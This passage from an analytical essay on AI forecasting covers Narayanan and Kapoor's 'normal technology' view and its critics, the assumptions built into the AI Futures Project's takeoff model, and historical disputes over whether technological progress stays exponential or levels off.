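Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident about what would raise it, and that a good policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high. They partly answer this in a footnote, saying that people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their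 risk estimates, so they examine only the reasons why those estimates might be too high. This rule is defensible in democratic debate, but it would bias anyone who used it to decide what to believe.

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their own expectations the following year in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as normal technologies even though both transformed society. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe AI today, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. Each of these needs separate support, since someone could accept the prediction and still want governments to plan for it being wrong.

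In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same work, Narayanan separates the invention of new methods from the products people build with them and from the slow spread of those products. He sees a big gap between models and products, and notes that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful. This is a good reason to expect the economic effects of AI to lag behind its abilities, so the argument for the prediction is not an appeal to ignorance. The reason applies less well to AI research itself, because an AI company can start using its own new system on the day it works.

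Critics have mostly attacked the word "normal". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* objects that even a smooth, gradual path over a few decades would not be normal if it led to machines that can replace people in much of their work. *AI is not normal technology* agrees that the effects may be gradual at first, but argues that it does not follow that AI resembles past technologies.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, calls its disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". The group of forecasters expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that present limits won't matter. In the mixture, Narayanan and Kapoor give nearly all the weight to trend continuation, while the AI Futures Project gives most of it to feedback. Slow adoption of AI in hospitals or law firms would therefore do little to change the group's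 mind.

### Defaults inside a takeoff model

Even a detailed model relies on defaults, because someone has to choose its equations. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates progress from an automated coder, which could replace all of an AI company's programmers, to a superintelligence far better than the best humans at virtually all mental work. With co-author Eli Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance that this will take less than a year. He raises that to 30% to allow for things the model leaves out, such as AI that speeds up the design and production of chips.

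The group published an earlier model in April 2025. With median settings, one version of it predicted superhuman programming in January 2027. The new model predicts it in December 2031. New parameter estimates account for only about one of the five years' difference. About two come from a different treatment of how AI speeds up research before programming becomes superhuman. The old model assumed that software doesn't become harder to improve, so doubling the speed of research would double the rate of progress forever. The authors write that they hadn't realised they were making this assumption.

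The revision also changed the model's account of feedback. In the old model, each doubling of research speed took about 70% as long as the one before. In the new one, the median result is that better research judgement alone would make each doubling take 20% longer than the last, though doublings still get shorter in 38% of simulations. The median went from acceleration to slowdown mainly because the group adopted a new framework. Growing computing power can still make takeoff fast in the new model.

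Even this model contains a smoothness prior. It extrapolates METR's time horizons, and the authors argue that the curve must eventually rise to infinity because some future AI will beat people at tasks of any length. They represent this with a curve that steepens smoothly, though Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the authors, acknowledges that one could instead use a sudden shift at an unknown date. He also reports that the automated coder arrives in 2034 instead of 2029 if growth is steadily exponential and his other settings stay the same. There isn't yet enough data to tell which curve is right.

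The authors say that only some of the model's parameters rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. They let users change the settings, and they don't claim that anyone should trust the model completely. Kokotajlo thinks that, for now, disputes about how to model takeoff matter more than evidence about the values of the parameters. This is a fair answer, because the mistake about software progress would have been much harder to find if it had been part of someone's general impression of where AI was heading. But users can easily change only what the authors have made adjustable, so they should also compare models with different structures.

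### Disagreements about history

Some of these structural choices come from beliefs about how technology develops over centuries. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes about whether AI will transform society are mostly about history, not the machines. Fisher and Severini identify three underlying questions, which are whether intelligence without biology is possible and recognisable, over what period people can sensibly predict technology, and whether technological progress will accelerate, stay steady or stagnate. They think science can't prove the answers to any of them.

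The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have long disagreed about whether technological progress will stay exponential. Kurzweil believes that each technology eventually levels off, but that new ones take over and keep overall progress exponential. Modis thinks that growth under competition always meets a limit, so overall progress will level off too. The two curves can be almost identical for years. If something starts at 1 and doubles every year, it reaches 32 after five years and 1,024 after ten. With the same initial growth and a ceiling of 1,000, it reaches 31 after five years and 506 after ten.

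Forecasters have been wrong both when they assumed growth would continue and when they assumed it would level off. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the doubling of coal output, predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Modis fitted a flattening curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to settle at about 72%. It is now around 92% in the United States.

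Fisher and Severini conclude that people who expect AI to transform society soon have a heavy burden of proof, because they need favourable answers to all three questions. If each answer independently had a 70% chance of being favourable, the chance that all three were would be about 34%. Needing all three is therefore also a reason for lower confidence in the forecast. But Fisher and Severini may require too much. A forecast that AI will match human researchers in ten years requires progress to continue for ten years, not an exponential law that holds throughout history. It also requires machines that can do the research, whether or not philosophers would call them intelligent.

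The failed forecasts also count against their claim that science can't settle these questions. Modis used his curve to predict internet use, and he was wrong. A theory of all technological history may be too vague to test this way, but its supporters can still say what it implies for the next five years of AI.
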